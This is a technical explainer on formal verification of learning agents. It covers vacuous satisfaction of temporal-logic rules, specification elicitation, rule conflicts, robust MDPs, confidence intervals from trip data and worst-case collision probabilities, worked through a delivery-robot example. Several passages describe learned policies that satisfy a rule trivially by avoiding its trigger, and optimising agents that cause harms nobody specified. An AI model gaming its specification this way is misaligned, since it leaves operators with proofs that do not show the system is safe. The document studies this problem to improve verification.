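A correct formula can still hold for a trivial reason. If a robot always takes a route where it meets nobody, "stop when a person is near" is true of every run, and would be true even if the brakes didn't work. Verification researchers call this vacuity. A robot that avoids collisions by never moving is a similar case.

*Formal Requirement Elicitation and Debugging for Testing and Verification of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2016) describes a simple test that replaces the rule with the claim that its trigger never occurs, here G ¬near. If the system's runs also satisfy this claim, they never triggered the rule. The result depends on the system as well as the formula, so reading the formula alone is not enough. According to *Robust Vacuity for Branching Temporal Logic* (2010), Beatty and Bryant described the problem in 1994. *Bounded Loops* (2026) reports that commercial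 model checkers now test for it as a standard step.

Policies that an agent learns by trial and error can have the same problem. Bacchiani (2026), in *Satisfaction Is Not Explanation*, used FrozenLake, a small grid where an agent must reach a goal without falling into a hole. An extra rule required an agent that entered a certain square to visit a reset square later. Some routes used both squares and others avoided the first, and both kinds reached the goal equally well. Bacchiani measured how often a policy's successful runs would still have satisfied the formula if resetting had been impossible. When the reward depended only on satisfying the formula, 44 of 50 trained policies scored higher on this measure than comparable policies did on average. In a taxi example, every trained policy avoided the situation that triggered a maintenance rule, so none tested that rule.

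Vacuity isn't always a fault. A robot that keeps away from people is arguably safer than one that approaches them and then stops. It becomes a problem if a person turns up on a route where the model had none, because the operator then can't tell from the proof whether the robot will stop. Bacchiani recommends adding test scenarios that force the trigger to occur.

### Do examples match people's judgement?

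A non-trivial formula can still be wrong. If the writer reverses the stopping rule, as in the air conditioning example, it becomes G(stopped → near), meaning that the robot stops only when a person is near. The quickest way to find the mistake is to show the operator a run in which a person is near and the robot drives on. This run satisfies the formula, but the operator will presumably reject it.

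*Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) stresses that only the user can say whether a specification is right. Tools can still test it against cases the user has approved. A good specification accepts the correct results and rejects altered, incorrect versions of them. One specification, for a program that finds the elements two lists share, required the result to have no repeats and to contain only elements found in both lists. Expert reviewers had rated it as strong, but an automated test of this type showed that an empty result always satisfies it.

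People also seem to judge concrete cases better than abstract descriptions. Lahiri reports a study in which 15 professional developers assessed AI-written code correctly 40% of the time on their own and 84% of the time with a tool that showed them example inputs and outputs to approve or reject.

Roy and Huang (2026), in *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries*, apply this idea to temporal logic. Their program keeps a list of all formulas up to a certain size that agree with the user's answers so far. It picks two, finds a run on which they disagree, and asks the user whether that run is acceptable. Either answer eliminates one of the two. In their example, a robot must follow every pickup with a delivery before it picks up anything else. One rival formula only required a delivery at some point after each pickup. The run "pickup, pickup, delivery" satisfies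 the rival but violates the intended rule. The program found the right formula after 16 labelled runs with a plain-language hint, and after 20 without it.

When the program compared all the rival formulas, it found all 36 formulas in the test set, using on average fewer than seven labels beyond the first ten. But the labels came from a simulated user that never made a mistake. A real person who mislabels one run could eliminate the correct formula, because the program discards every formula that conflicts with a label. The program also needed the approximate size of the formula in advance.

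Roy and Huang add a probably approximately correct (PAC) guarantee, an error bound that holds with a stated confidence. If the final formula agrees with the user on P new random runs, then with confidence 1 − δ it disagrees on at most a fraction ln(1/δ)/P of such runs. For example, 60 agreements give a bound of 5% with 95% confidence. This is weak for safety rules because, if fewer than 5% of random runs include a collision, the formula could be wrong about all of them and still meet the bound. Users of this method should deliberately add dangerous runs.

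### Do the rules conflict?

Rules that make sense individually may be impossible to follow together. Suppose the operator also forbids the robot to stop on a crossing, G(crossing → ¬stopped). A satisfiability checker finds no conflict with the rule about people, because a robot that never meets anyone can follow both. The conflict appears only when the operator adds that at some point a person will be near one step before the robot is on the crossing, F(near ∧ X crossing). No run satisfies all three formulas. A conflict check therefore needs to include the situations the rules are meant to cover.

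Andresel and colleagues found the same pattern with three sentences: every request must be granted, requests will not be granted, and some request will be made. The first two are compatible if nobody ever requests anything. When the third is added, the checker reports a conflict and lists the formulas responsible.

This list can also expose mistranslations. When the second sentence read "no request shall be granted", the model translated it as "there is never a request". The checker still reported a conflict, but this time it was between that formula and the third sentence, and this pointed to the faulty translation. With two other wordings, one version of the tool joined the rules with "or" instead of "and", which hides the conflict. These few small tests don't show how often the check would catch such errors in a long list of requirements.

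### Who sets the acceptable probability?

The operator can't use any of these checks to determine whether 95% is the right threshold. An engineer can calculate how much slower deliveries become as the limit gets stricter, but not how much delay is worth accepting to avoid a collision. People choosing a threshold should probably see it as an expected number of incidents per year, next to the exact definition of an incident. At 20 errands a day, a 5% chance of collision per errand allows an average of one collision a day. Hardly anyone would accept that if "collision" means hitting a person, though they might if it includes brushing against a hedge.

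The people affected may also disagree. Customers want fast deliveries, while residents along the short route carry most of the risk. Applying the strictest limit anyone asks for gives everyone a veto. Ammann lists two alternatives as research topics: processes for stakeholders to deliberate over acceptable risks, and formal bargaining solutions, including for cases where people's attitudes to risk are only partly known.

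The best-known bargaining solution, John Nash's, picks the outcome that maximises the product of the two sides' gains compared with no agreement. Suppose there is no delivery service without an agreement. Residents would accept a collision risk r of up to 5% per errand to have the service, and the operator can't run it below 1%. If each side's gain changes linearly with r, the product is (r − 1)(5 − r), with r in per cent. It is largest at r = 3, so the specification would require a 97% chance of no collision per errand. The result depends heavily on who has the right to refuse. If the operator may legally run the robot at 5% without anyone's consent, the operator gains nothing by accepting a lower risk, and the threshold stays at 95%.

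### Harms that resist definition

Many people doubt that this approach can cover the harms that matter most. *Key Concepts in AI Safety*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, makes the general point that for many tasks it is difficult to capture the nuances of what people intend in precise mathematical language. "Never collide" is easy to write, but there is no obvious way to translate "don't frighten anyone" or "treat people with respect" into propositions that a sensor could report. If the formula covers only what is easy to measure, the proof may give people false confidence about the harms it leaves out.

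The usual reply is that a specification can be useful without being complete. Lahiri argues that even a few checks, at the points where a misunderstanding is most likely, provide protection worth the effort. A proved limit on collisions is valuable even if nobody can define considerate driving, and people can add rules as they discover new harms.

This reply seems right as long as nobody mistakes a partial specification for a complete one. It is weaker when the agent optimises hard, because forbidding one harm can make the agent more likely to cause another. A robot that must not collide might wait in the middle of the pavement and block wheelchair users. The operator can forbid that too, once somebody has noticed it. Adding constraints this way is manageable for a machine with one narrow job, but much harder for a general-purpose agent.

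## Describing and measuring what is not known about the environment

An engineer needs transition probabilities to check even a correct formula, but nobody knows the exact ones for the robot's routes. A robust MDP replaces the single transition function of an ordinary MDP with an uncertainty set, which contains every transition function the engineer considers possible. The states, actions and rewards stay the same. A policy satisfies a specification in a robust MDP only if it does so under every transition function in the set.

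Researchers usually describe planning with a set of possible transition probabilities as a game. The agent chooses actions, and an imagined opponent called nature chooses the worst transition probabilities that the set allows. Nature is a way of reasoning about every possibility at once and does not imply that the real environment is hostile. The rules for nature's moves determine how cautious the resulting guarantee is.

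### Forms of uncertainty set

| Form | What the engineer states | Example for the robot |
|---|---|---|
| Intervals (interval MDP) | A lower and an upper bound for each transition probability | A short trip ends in a collision with a probability between 1% and 4% |
| L1 ball | A best estimate for each action, and a limit on the total error | Delivery 75%, return 23% and collision 2%, with errors adding up to at most 10 percentage points |
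| Finite list | Several complete models, one of which is true | There are roadworks on one of the two routes |
| Shared parameters | A formula for each probability, with unknown numbers that appear in several formulas | Rain raises the risk on both routes |
| Parameters with a prior | The same formulas, and how likely each value of the unknown numbers is | Rain raises the risk on both routes, and it rains on 30% of days |

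Intervals are the most common way to describe uncertain probabilities. The probabilities for an action must add up to 1, so the worst end of an interval isn't always possible. In an example from Badings and colleagues, an action has two outcomes, one with a probability between 0.5 and 0.8 and the other with a probability between 0.2 and 0.4. The first probability can't be lower than 0.6, because the second can't be higher than 0.4.

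An L1 ball limits the sum of the absolute errors in an action's outcome probabilities. Any probability added to one outcome has to come from others, so a total error of 10 percentage points allows a shift of 5. In the table's example, that shift can raise the collision probability from 2% to 7%. This is a drawback for safety work because the whole shift may fall on the rare outcome that matters most. Separate intervals can be much narrower for rare outcomes than for common ones.

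A finite list of models can specify which possibilities occur together. If there are roadworks on only one of the two routes, a list of two models can represent this, while separate intervals for each route would also allow roadworks on both at once. The agent may also find out which model it is in, so the best policy can depend on what has happened so far. Computation is harder with a finite list. Suilen and colleagues report that deciding whether some policy reaches its target with certainty in every model on the list is PSPACE-complete, and most computer scientists believe that PSPACE-complete problems are even harder than NP-complete ones.

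A prior over the unknown parameters lets the engineer say how often a guarantee holds. Suilen and colleagues give the example of a drone whose risk depends on the weather. The engineer gets a probability distribution for the parameters from weather records and uses it to estimate how likely the drone is to fly safely on a random day.

One way to answer such questions is to sample. Oura and Ito (2025), in *Probability-Raising Causality for Uncertain Parametric Markov Decision Processes with PAC Guarantees*, draw parameter values at random, run a model checker on each resulting MDP, and look for states that make failure more likely. If all N samples pass a yes-or-no check, their bound implies, with confidence β, that a new sample will pass with a probability of at least (1 − β)^(1/N). For example, if a fixed policy keeps the collision risk below 5% on each of 100 randomly chosen days, we can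 be 95% confident that it does so on at least 97% of all days.

This answer separates the risk on a given day from the share of days on which the limit holds, while an average over all days combines the two. But an engineer who used the same 100 days to choose the policy would need a weaker bound.

### What nature may choose

An uncertainty set is rectangular if fixing the unknown values in one part of the model does not restrict them elsewhere. In the stricter version, (s, a)-rectangularity, the values can vary independently for every state-action pair. Separate risk intervals for the short and long routes have this property. The looser version, s-rectangularity, only requires independence between states. If rain raises the risk on both routes, the set is no longer (s, a)-rectangular, but it is still s-rectangular because the robot chooses between the routes in the same state. If the same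 rain also affected a junction further on, the set would not be rectangular in either sense.

Engineers often assume rectangularity even when they know it is false, mainly because it makes the worst case much easier to compute. This is safe as long as the rectangular set contains the original one. The larger set may include impossible combinations, such as rain on one route and sunshine on the other, but it still includes the true model. The guarantee therefore remains valid, though it is more cautious than necessary.

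With an s-rectangular set, it matters whether nature sees the agent's last action before choosing the probabilities. In an example from Suilen and colleagues, the agent picks action a or b. Action a yields 50 with probability x and 100 otherwise, and action b yields 100 with probability x and 50 otherwise, where x is unknown but lies between 0.1 and 0.9.

If nature sees the action, it picks x = 0.9 against a and x = 0.1 against b. Either way, the agent receives 0.9 × 50 + 0.1 × 100 = 55 on average. If nature chooses without seeing the action, the worst it can do is x = 0.5, which makes both actions worth 75. The agent can guarantee an average of 75 by tossing a fair coin to choose between a and b, because any x that lowers the expected payoff of one action raises that of the other by the same amount. Tossing a coin doesn't help if nature sees the result before choosing x.

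The right value depends on the source of the uncertainty. The weather doesn't respond to a robot's coin toss, so 75 seems the fairer figure. Drivers who see the robot turn into their street may respond, in which case 55 is safer. Suilen and colleagues note that papers often leave this assumption unstated, so two robust guarantees for the same model may not be comparable.

Another rule determines whether nature can choose a new collision probability each time the robot returns to the start and takes the short route again. Static uncertainty, where nature must keep its first choice, suits a fixed quantity that nobody has measured well. Dynamic uncertainty, where nature can choose again, suits traffic that changes from trip to trip.

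For (s, a)-rectangular sets, the engineer often doesn't need to decide whether nature must keep one model or can switch at every step. Suilen and colleagues cite a result by Iyengar that the best guaranteed reward is the same under both rules if the agent and nature each base their choices only on the current state. This equivalence can fail when the agent can't fully observe the state. The rule also matters for a finite list of models, because if nature could switch models at every step, nothing the agent learned on one trip would help it on the next.

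### From recorded trips to intervals

Suppose the operator has records of 200 trips down the short route, of which 150 ended in delivery, 46 in a return to the start and 4 in a collision. The obvious estimates are 75%, 23% and 2%. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues use the Clopper–Pearson method to turn such counts into intervals.

For an outcome that occurred k times in n trials, the upper limit is the probability p at which k or fewer occurrences would have only a small chance, τ/2. The lower limit is the probability at which k or more occurrences would have that same small chance. The interval then contains the true probability with confidence of at least 1 − τ. For the 4 collisions in 200 trips, the upper limit is the solution of

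Σ (from i = 0 to 4) C(200, i) pⁱ (1 − p)²⁰⁰⁻ⁱ = τ/2

where C(200, i) is the number of ways to choose i trips out of 200.

The operator needs all three intervals to contain their true values. If each interval misses with probability at most τ, the probability that at least one misses is at most 3τ. Setting τ to 0.05/3 therefore gives 95% joint confidence, and the right-hand side of the equation becomes about 0.0083.

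| Outcome of a short trip | Count | Estimate | Interval at 95% joint confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delivery | 150 | 75% | 67% to 82% |
| Return to the start | 46 | 23% | 16% to 31% |
| Collision | 4 | 2% | 0.4% to 5.8% |

The 2% estimate is well within the operator's 5% limit, but the upper end of the interval exceeds it even for a single trip. The highest collision probability can also occur together with the lowest delivery probability, which leaves a return probability of about 27%, also within its interval.

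The intervals' 95% confidence level is separate from the specification's requirement that at least 95% of errands be free of collisions. It means that the method produces three correct intervals in at least 95% of its uses. In the remaining cases, the true model may lie outside the set, and a proof based on the set may then be wrong, so the proof gives only a PAC guarantee.

Correcting for several estimates widens the interval surprisingly little. An interval for collisions alone, at 95% confidence, would have an upper limit of 5.0% instead of 5.8%. In a model with a million transitions, the same 4 collisions in 200 trips would give an upper limit of about 13%. With 1,000 trips and the same proportions, the upper limit in the table would fall to about 3.3%.

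The choice of method can change the margin considerably. Many papers use Hoeffding's inequality, which adds the same margin, √(ln(2/τ)/(2n)), to every estimate from n trials. For the robot the margin is 10.9 percentage points, so the collision probability could be as high as 12.9%. Badings and colleagues call this bound very conservative in practice. Clopper–Pearson gives a tighter bound because it accounts for the smaller variation in counts of rare events.

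### Getting more from the same data

Separate intervals for each transition leave out any structure the transitions share. *Robust Parameter Learning for Uncertain MDPs* (Schnitzer, Abate and Parker, 2026) uses this structure to get tighter bounds. In its main example, a Mars rover communicates over two unreliable satellite channels, and a message gets through with probability v₁θ₁ + v₂θ₂. The weights v₁ and v₂ are known and depend on the rover's position, while the channel reliabilities θ₁ and θ₂ are unknown but the same everywhere.

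1. Compute an interval for each distinct formula, pooling the data from all transitions that share it.
2. Treat each interval, from l to u, as a constraint on the parameters, l ≤ v₁θ₁ + v₂θ₂ ≤ u. Keep only the values of θ₁ and θ₂ that satisfy all the constraints.
3. For each formula, find the smallest and largest values it can take within the remaining region. These are the new, narrower limits.

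The result is an ordinary interval MDP, which existing software can solve. Schnitzer and colleagues tested the method on six families of models, using 100,000 simulated runs and 99.9% confidence. On the smallest rover model, pooled intervals showed only that the best policy's probability of success was between 0 and 0.797. The new method narrowed this to between 0.488 and 0.515, and took 115 seconds instead of 92. When the program also chose which runs to carry out, using the shared parameters gave the same guarantee with as little as a tenth of the data.

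The gains vary a lot between models. On an aircraft example, the interval narrowed from 0.745–0.906 to 0.805–0.865, a useful but smaller gain. On one large betting game with about 185,000 different formulas, the method didn't finish within two hours. A faster version, which keeps only one interval per parameter, sometimes gave wider bounds than the pooled intervals alone.

The method relies on its formulas being correct. If the robot's collision risk were proportional to the number of roads it crosses, with four on the short route and one on the long route, the long route's limit of 1% would cap the short route's risk at 4%. This is below the 5.8% limit based on the trip records, but it would be wrong if the roads are not equally dangerous. The operator has no evidence that risk is proportional to the number of roads crossed, so the short route's limit remains 5.8%.

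Shared parameters allow a check on the model that separate intervals don't. If the formulas are correct, the probability that no parameter values satisfy all the constraints is at most δ, where 1 − δ is the confidence level. Finding none is therefore strong evidence that a formula is wrong, and Schnitzer and colleagues suggest falling back on the separate intervals in that case. Finding some doesn't show that the formulas are correct, because wrong formulas may also fit the data, especially when there is little of it.

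### Outcomes that nobody has observed

If the robot has made 200 trips without falling into the canal, the probability of a fall per trip could still be as high as 1.5%, at 95% confidence. After a million trips without a fall, the limit would be about three in a million. The limit never reaches zero, so no amount of data can prove that a transition doesn't exist.

For some requirements, it hardly matters whether a transition is impossible or just very unlikely. A tiny probability of falling into a canal, for example, changes the result only slightly. However, Badings and colleagues note that most solution methods for robust MDPs assume that the engineer knows which transitions are possible, even if not how likely they are. Without that knowledge, the choice of probabilities can add or remove transitions, which makes rich temporal formulas harder to check.

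The usual remedy is to assume that every possible transition has at least some minimum probability, p_min. The chance of not seeing a possible outcome in n trials is then at most (1 − p_min)ⁿ. If p_min is 1%, 299 trials without an outcome are enough to rule it out with 95% confidence. If p_min is 0.1%, it takes 2,995. *Regret-Free Reinforcement Learning for LTL Specifications* (2024) uses this idea to find the graph of an unknown MDP. Its algorithm tries each action in each state until it has enough samples to treat every unseen transition as impossible.

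Hamel-De le Court and colleagues describe a test that uses the intervals. If the lower limits of the observed outcomes add up to more than 1 − p_min, the test rules out another outcome. With 200 trips, the robot's three lower limits leave roughly a sixth of the probability unassigned, so the test would rule out only unseen outcomes that happen on at least one trip in six. The direct count is much more sensitive here.

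Data can't confirm p_min either, so it has to come from knowledge of how the system works. In a board game or a communication protocol, the designer may know the smallest probability because somebody programmed it. On a public road, setting p_min to 0.1% means assuming that nothing rarer than one in a thousand ever happens, which is hard to defend when rare events are often the main safety concern. It may be more honest to reserve a small probability for unseen outcomes and count them as failures.

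### Which requirements can finite data settle?

Some requirements are so sensitive to small probabilities that no finite sample is enough. If a machine fails with probability e at each step, it survives t steps with probability (1 − e)ᵗ.

| Failure probability per step | Safe for 100 steps | Safe for 10,000 steps | Safe for ever |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 99.99% | 99% | 0% |
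| 1 in 10,000 | 99% | 37% | 0% |
| 1 in 100 | 37% | practically 0% | 0% |

The 100-step figure changes smoothly with e, so a good estimate of e gives a good estimate of the risk. The probability of staying safe forever drops from 100% to 0% as soon as e is above zero. Any finite record without failures is compatible with both e = 0 and a very small e, so we can't tell from it which of the two probabilities is right.

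Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021) proved a general version of this observation in *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives*. They call a formula learnable if some algorithm can find a policy within ε of the best one, with probability at least 1 − δ, in every possible environment. The number of samples may depend on the formula, ε, δ and the numbers of states and actions, but not on the unknown probabilities. They showed that an LTL formula is learnable exactly when it is finitary, meaning that a fixed number of steps is always enough to determine whether a run satisfies it. For example, "no collision in the first 100 steps" is finitary, but "never collide" and "deliver eventually" are not.

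The proof uses pairs of environments that an agent can't tell apart. In the simplest pair, the agent starts in a state g and has to reach a state h. In one environment, the first action leads to h with probability p, and the second leads to a dead end with probability p. Otherwise the agent stays at g and can try again. In the other environment, the two actions swap roles. An agent that knows the right action succeeds with certainty, but an agent that has never seen anything happen at g can only guess.

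The chance of seeing nothing in N attempts is (1 − p)ᴺ. From this, Yang and colleagues derive that any successful algorithm needs at least

N ≥ log(2δ) / log(1 − p)

samples. For δ = 10%, that means 161 samples if p is 1%, and about 1.6 million if p is one in a million. Since p can be as small as one likes, no number of samples is enough for every environment. "Never enter the dead end" is just as hard in this example. The authors also ran several existing learning algorithms and found that they needed more and more samples as p shrank. *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) reached a weaker version of the theorem independently.

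A deadline is therefore the simplest solution. *Computably Continuous Reinforcement-Learning Objectives are PAC-learnable* (Yang, Littman and Carbin, 2023) shows that an objective is learnable if, for any tolerance ε, there is some number of steps after which nothing can change the score by more than ε. Objectives with a deadline meet this condition, and so do discounted rewards. With a discount factor of 0.99 and rewards between 0 and 1 at each step, everything after the first 917 steps adds at most 0.01 to a total that could be as high as 100.

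Replacing an "eventually" requirement with a discounted reward can change which policy is best. Suppose a robot earns 0.99ᵏ for delivering a parcel at step k. A route that always delivers after 100 steps scores 0.37, while a route that delivers after one step but fails half the time scores 0.50, so the agent prefers the route that loses half the parcels. *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning* proves that no discounted reward fixed in advance avoids this problem for all transition probabilities, and the same holds for safety requirements.

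The other way out is to assume something about the environment. Palasamudram, Svoboda and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Reachability*, list three quantities that earlier work used to restore PAC guarantees for temporal logic:

- the minimum transition probability
- the mixing time, which measures how quickly long-run behaviour settles down
- the expected distance, roughly the number of steps it takes to reach the target

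All of these are normally unknown, so the guarantee depends on somebody's ability to bound them.

*Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning for Constrained Recurrence Objectives* (Wagner, Witzman and Ong, 2025) calculates how much data is needed under such assumptions when a simulator can sample any action in any state. The amount depends on B, a bound on the expected number of steps before the system settles into the part of the model where it will stay. If reaching the target or the danger ends the run, about B/ε² samples per action in each state are enough, ignoring constants and logarithms. Assuming such a bound also removes the problem in the table above. For example, if the machine must either stay safe forever or fail within 1,000 steps on average, e must be either zero or at least 0.001.

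For requirements such as "keep returning to the charger", a bound on B isn't enough. A robot may circle forever with a small probability p of passing the charger on each round. It returns infinitely often if p is positive, but never if p is zero. The sample bound then gains a 1/p term, which Wagner and colleagues proved is unavoidable.

The delivery robot is an easy case. If at most 31% of short trips end in a return, the chance of five in a row is below 0.3%, so nearly every errand ends within a few trips. "Never collide" then behaves almost like a requirement with a deadline. B is about 1.5 trips, and an accuracy of one percentage point would take on the order of 15,000 simulated trips per route, again ignoring constants. The guarantee allows the constraint to be missed by that same percentage point, so an operator who needs 95% should set the algorithm's requirement to 96%.

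Palasamudram and colleagues give an algorithm that needs no known bound on the minimum transition probability. At stage k, it sets its guess for this probability, its tolerance and its permitted chance of error all to 1/2ᵏ. Eventually the guess falls below the true minimum, and from then on each stage has a valid PAC guarantee. Later, the tolerance becomes smaller than the gap between the best policies and the next best, so a policy within the tolerance must be one of the best. Because the permitted chances of error add up to a finite number, only finitely many stages fail, with probability 1.

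This is a strong result for learning, and it extends to LTL because checking an LTL formula reduces to checking whether certain states are reached. It is much less useful for approving a system, because a safety case needs a statement that holds on the day the robot starts work. The stage after which every policy is optimal depends on the unknown probabilities, so nobody can tell from the data whether the algorithm has reached that stage.

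### When the record no longer fits the world

Every interval so far is valid only if one fixed set of probabilities produced the data and will still apply later. Badings and colleagues mention hardware failures and gradual wear as reasons why this may be false. If the robot's brakes wear out, an interval computed from 200 trips with good brakes no longer describes how the robot behaves. The interval stays just as narrow, because its width reflects only the number of trips.

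One way to handle a changing environment is to use a sliding window, which discards old data. Suppose the operator counts only the last 50 trips and finds 1 collision. The estimate is still 2%, but the upper limit rises from 5.8% to about 13%. A shorter window adapts faster but gives wider intervals, and the right length depends on how fast the environment changes, which is usually also unknown. Badings and colleagues also describe a method that updates the intervals as new data arrive. It adapts well in experiments but has no formal guarantee of correctness.

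A missing state can make the intervals wrong even if nothing in the world changes. Suppose 25 of the 200 trips were made while children were walking to school, and 3 of the 4 collisions happened on those trips. The collision rate was 12% during the school run and about 0.6% at other times. The model has no state for the time of day, so it combines the two rates into 2%. As long as the mix of trips stays the same, the interval of 0.4% to 5.8% describes an average trip fairly well. If the operator launches a breakfast service, the true risk on those trips may be around 12%, and more data from the old schedule would narrow the interval without correcting it.

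An engineer who suspects that the time of day matters can split the records and add a state, but each state then has less data. Algorithms can also infer the states from observations. According to Badings and colleagues, those for MDPs assume that the underlying system is deterministic so that they can identify states uniquely, and they produce single estimates instead of intervals. They can also find only distinctions that show up in the data. If nobody has ever stolen a parcel, the learned states will omit theft, just as the engineer's own states do.

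## Computing the worst-case chance of breaking the constraint

The records of 200 trips are consistent with a collision probability of up to 5.8% on a single short trip. The operator's 5% limit applies to the whole errand, which can include several such trips. An engineer therefore has to combine the risks of separate trips, each known only as a range.

### The robust Bellman equation

Let x(s) be the highest probability of breaking the specification that nature can force from state s when the agent acts as safely as possible. In a state where the agent has already broken the specification, x is 1. In a state where it can no longer break it, x is 0. For every other state,

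x(s) = min over a of max over P ∈ 𝒫(s, a) of Σ P(s′) x(s′)

Here 𝒫(s, a) is the uncertainty set for action a in state s, and the sum runs over the next states s′. This is a robust version of the Bellman equation, the standard equation for planning in MDPs. For each action, it uses the probabilities in the uncertainty set that make harm most likely, and the agent then takes the action with the lowest worst-case chance of harm. The equation assumes (s, a)-rectangularity, which means that the choice of probabilities for one state and action doesn't restrict the choice for any other. If the formula needs memory, s is a state of the product of the MDP and the automaton.

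To solve the equation by robust value iteration, the engineer first sets x to 1 in states where the agent has already broken the specification and to 0 everywhere else. The engineer then repeatedly computes the right-hand side for every state and uses the results as the new values of x. After n rounds, x(s) is the worst-case probability of a violation within n steps, so the values rise towards the true answer and never exceed it.

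Value iteration approaches the worst-case chance from below, so stopping early understates the risk. That is the wrong direction to err in a safety check. Suilen and colleagues list several variants that address such accuracy problems. One of them, interval iteration, adds a second sequence that starts too high and comes down, and the engineer stops when the two are close together. But the second sequence can get stuck. If the robot can wait at the start, the equation for waiting is x = x, which any number satisfies, so the sequence can stay above the correct answer, which is the smallest solution. The software has to deal with such loops before it starts.

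### How nature assigns the probabilities

Each round requires the inner maximum for every action in every state. With intervals, nature can find it by sorting. For the short route, the steps are:

1. Rank the possible next states from worst to best for the agent, using the current values of x. A collision comes first (x = 1), then a return to the start, then delivery (x = 0).
2. Give every next state its lower limit. That is 0.4% for a collision, 16% for a return and 67% for delivery, which leaves 16.6% to hand out.
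3. Raise the worst state to its upper limit, then the next worst, until nothing is left. The collision probability rises to 5.8%, which uses 5.4 points. The remaining 11.2 points go to a return, which ends at 27.2%, below its upper limit of 31%. Delivery stays at 67%.

The procedure for an L1 ball is similar. It adds half the permitted error to the probability of the worst state and subtracts the same amount from the probabilities of the best ones.

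Sorting is fast, so a round of robust value iteration takes only slightly longer than an ordinary one. Reversing the ranking gives the best case instead of the worst, which is useful when a check fails.

### The robot's worst case

Suppose the robot always takes the short route and tries again after each return. Write c, r and d for the probabilities of a collision, a return and a delivery on one trip. The equation for the start is then x = c + r·x, which gives

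x = c / (1 − r) = c / (c + d)

With the point estimates, the chance of breaking the constraint is 0.02/0.77, or about 2.6%, well within the limit. The worst-case probabilities raise it to 0.058/0.728, or about 8.0%, which is far over the limit. Value iteration approaches 8.0% in a few rounds, giving 5.8%, 7.4%, 7.8% and then 7.9%. Letting the probabilities change after each return makes no difference here, because the same ones are worst every time.

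With 2,000 recorded trips in the same proportions, the upper limit for a collision falls to about 2.9% and the lower limit for delivery rises to about 72.6%. The worst case is then about 3.8%, so the short route passes. Roughly 700 trips would be just enough for it to pass.

| Evidence | Always short | Short once, then long | Always long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point estimates from 200 trips | 2.6% | 2.2% | 1% |
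| Worst case from 200 trips | 8.0% | 6.1% | 1% |
| Worst case from 2,000 trips | 3.8% | 3.1% | 1% |

The 8.0% is the highest risk that the intervals allow, and the true risk could easily be near 2.6%. But an operator who has promised 95% can't use data from only 200 trips to justify even one short trip per errand, since "short once, then long" also fails.

Robust policy iteration is another way to find the safest policy. It starts from any policy, computes that policy's worst case, and switches to a better action wherever there is one. In the robot example, the starting policy "always short" has a worst-case risk of 8.0%. Switching to the long route lowers it to 1%. From there, one short trip would raise the risk to 6.1%, so no switch helps and the algorithm stops. The operator then knows that some policy meets the limit, but not which acceptable policy is fastest.

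### What can be computed exactly

The cost of an exact answer depends mainly on two properties of the uncertainty set. One is rectangularity. The other is convexity, which means that if two sets of probabilities are possible, every mixture of them is possible too. Intervals and L1 balls are convex, while a finite list of models isn't. Suilen and colleagues summarise results that Wiesemann and colleagues proved for discounted rewards when nature has to keep its first choice:

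| Uncertainty set | What nature's choices depend on | What the best policy may need | Evaluating a given policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convex | Separate for each state and action | Only the current state | Polynomial time |
| Convex | Separate for each state | The current state and random choice | Polynomial time |
| Convex | Linked across states | The history and random choice | NP-hard |
| Not convex | Separate for each state and action | Only the current state | NP-hard |
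| Not convex | Separate for each state, or linked | The history and random choice | NP-hard |

These results are about evaluating one policy. Finding a good policy is a further problem, for which earlier positive results covered approximate answers or particular kinds of uncertainty set. *On the Complexity of Robust Markov Decision Processes and Bisimulation Metrics* (Pérez, 2026) settles much of the exact case for convex sets described by linear inequalities, the form engineers usually use. The threshold problem is to decide whether some policy guarantees at least a given discounted reward.

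When the transition probabilities can vary independently for each state and action, the threshold problem is in NP, meaning that a computer can check a proposed solution, here a policy that depends only on the current state, in polynomial time. Once the policy is fixed, the worst case over these probabilities is the solution to a linear program. Duality, a standard technique, replaces the program's infinitely many constraints, one for each possible set of probabilities, with a small number. For a model with 1,000 states and ten inequalities per uncertainty set, the resulting program has at most 11,000 variables and 21,000 constraints, which is routine for modern solvers.

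When nature only has to choose separately for each state, the best policy may need to randomise, and there are infinitely many ways to do so. Pérez writes the threshold problem as a statement about real numbers, roughly "there are action probabilities such that, for all of nature's choices, the reward is high enough". Algorithms can decide such statements with a polynomial amount of memory (PSPACE), but the time they take may grow exponentially.

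Pérez also shows that robust policy iteration takes polynomial time if the discount factor γ is fixed. The bound on the number of rounds contains the factor 1/(1 − γ), so raising γ from 0.99 to 0.999 makes the bound more than ten times larger. This limits the result's use for safety constraints, because a collision on the tenth trip is as bad as one on the first. The natural discount factor for a violation probability is therefore 1, where the bound is infinite.

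### Parity games

The same paper gives one reason the threshold problem looked hard. In a parity game, two players move a token around a graph with numbered positions. One player wins if the highest number that comes up infinitely often is even, and the other wins if it is odd. Pérez shows how to turn any parity game into a robust MDP where nature has complete freedom over the next state and so effectively becomes the second player. A polynomial-time algorithm for the threshold problem would therefore also solve parity games in polynomial time, and the paper says it is a long-standing open question whether this can be done.

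That question has since been answered. In July 2026, *Improved subexponential analysis of the Random-Action-Removal algorithm for 2-player turn-based games* (2026) still dealt with subexponential bounds, which grow more slowly than an exponential but faster than any polynomial. In October, OpenAI released a large collection of AI-generated results. According to Fortnow (2026), in *OpenAI Math Collection*, these include quasi-polynomial algorithms, which come much closer to polynomial time, for a family of games that includes stochastic ones. Parity games already had such algorithms. Kalai (2026), in *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News*, then reported a polynomial-time algorithm for finding the best strategy in zero-sum stochastic games with perfect information. Parity games reduce to these games, so they can also be solved in polynomial time.

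This result on stochastic games removes the known obstacle to solving robust MDPs in polynomial time, but it doesn't by itself provide an algorithm for them. A robust MDP becomes a stochastic game if nature picks among the corners of each uncertainty set, which are the extreme combinations of probabilities that the inequalities allow. If the corners are few enough to list, the game is small and the new algorithm applies. But the number of corners can be exponential in the number of inequalities, and then just writing down the game takes too long. The result doesn't settle whether this problem can be avoided for every convex set.

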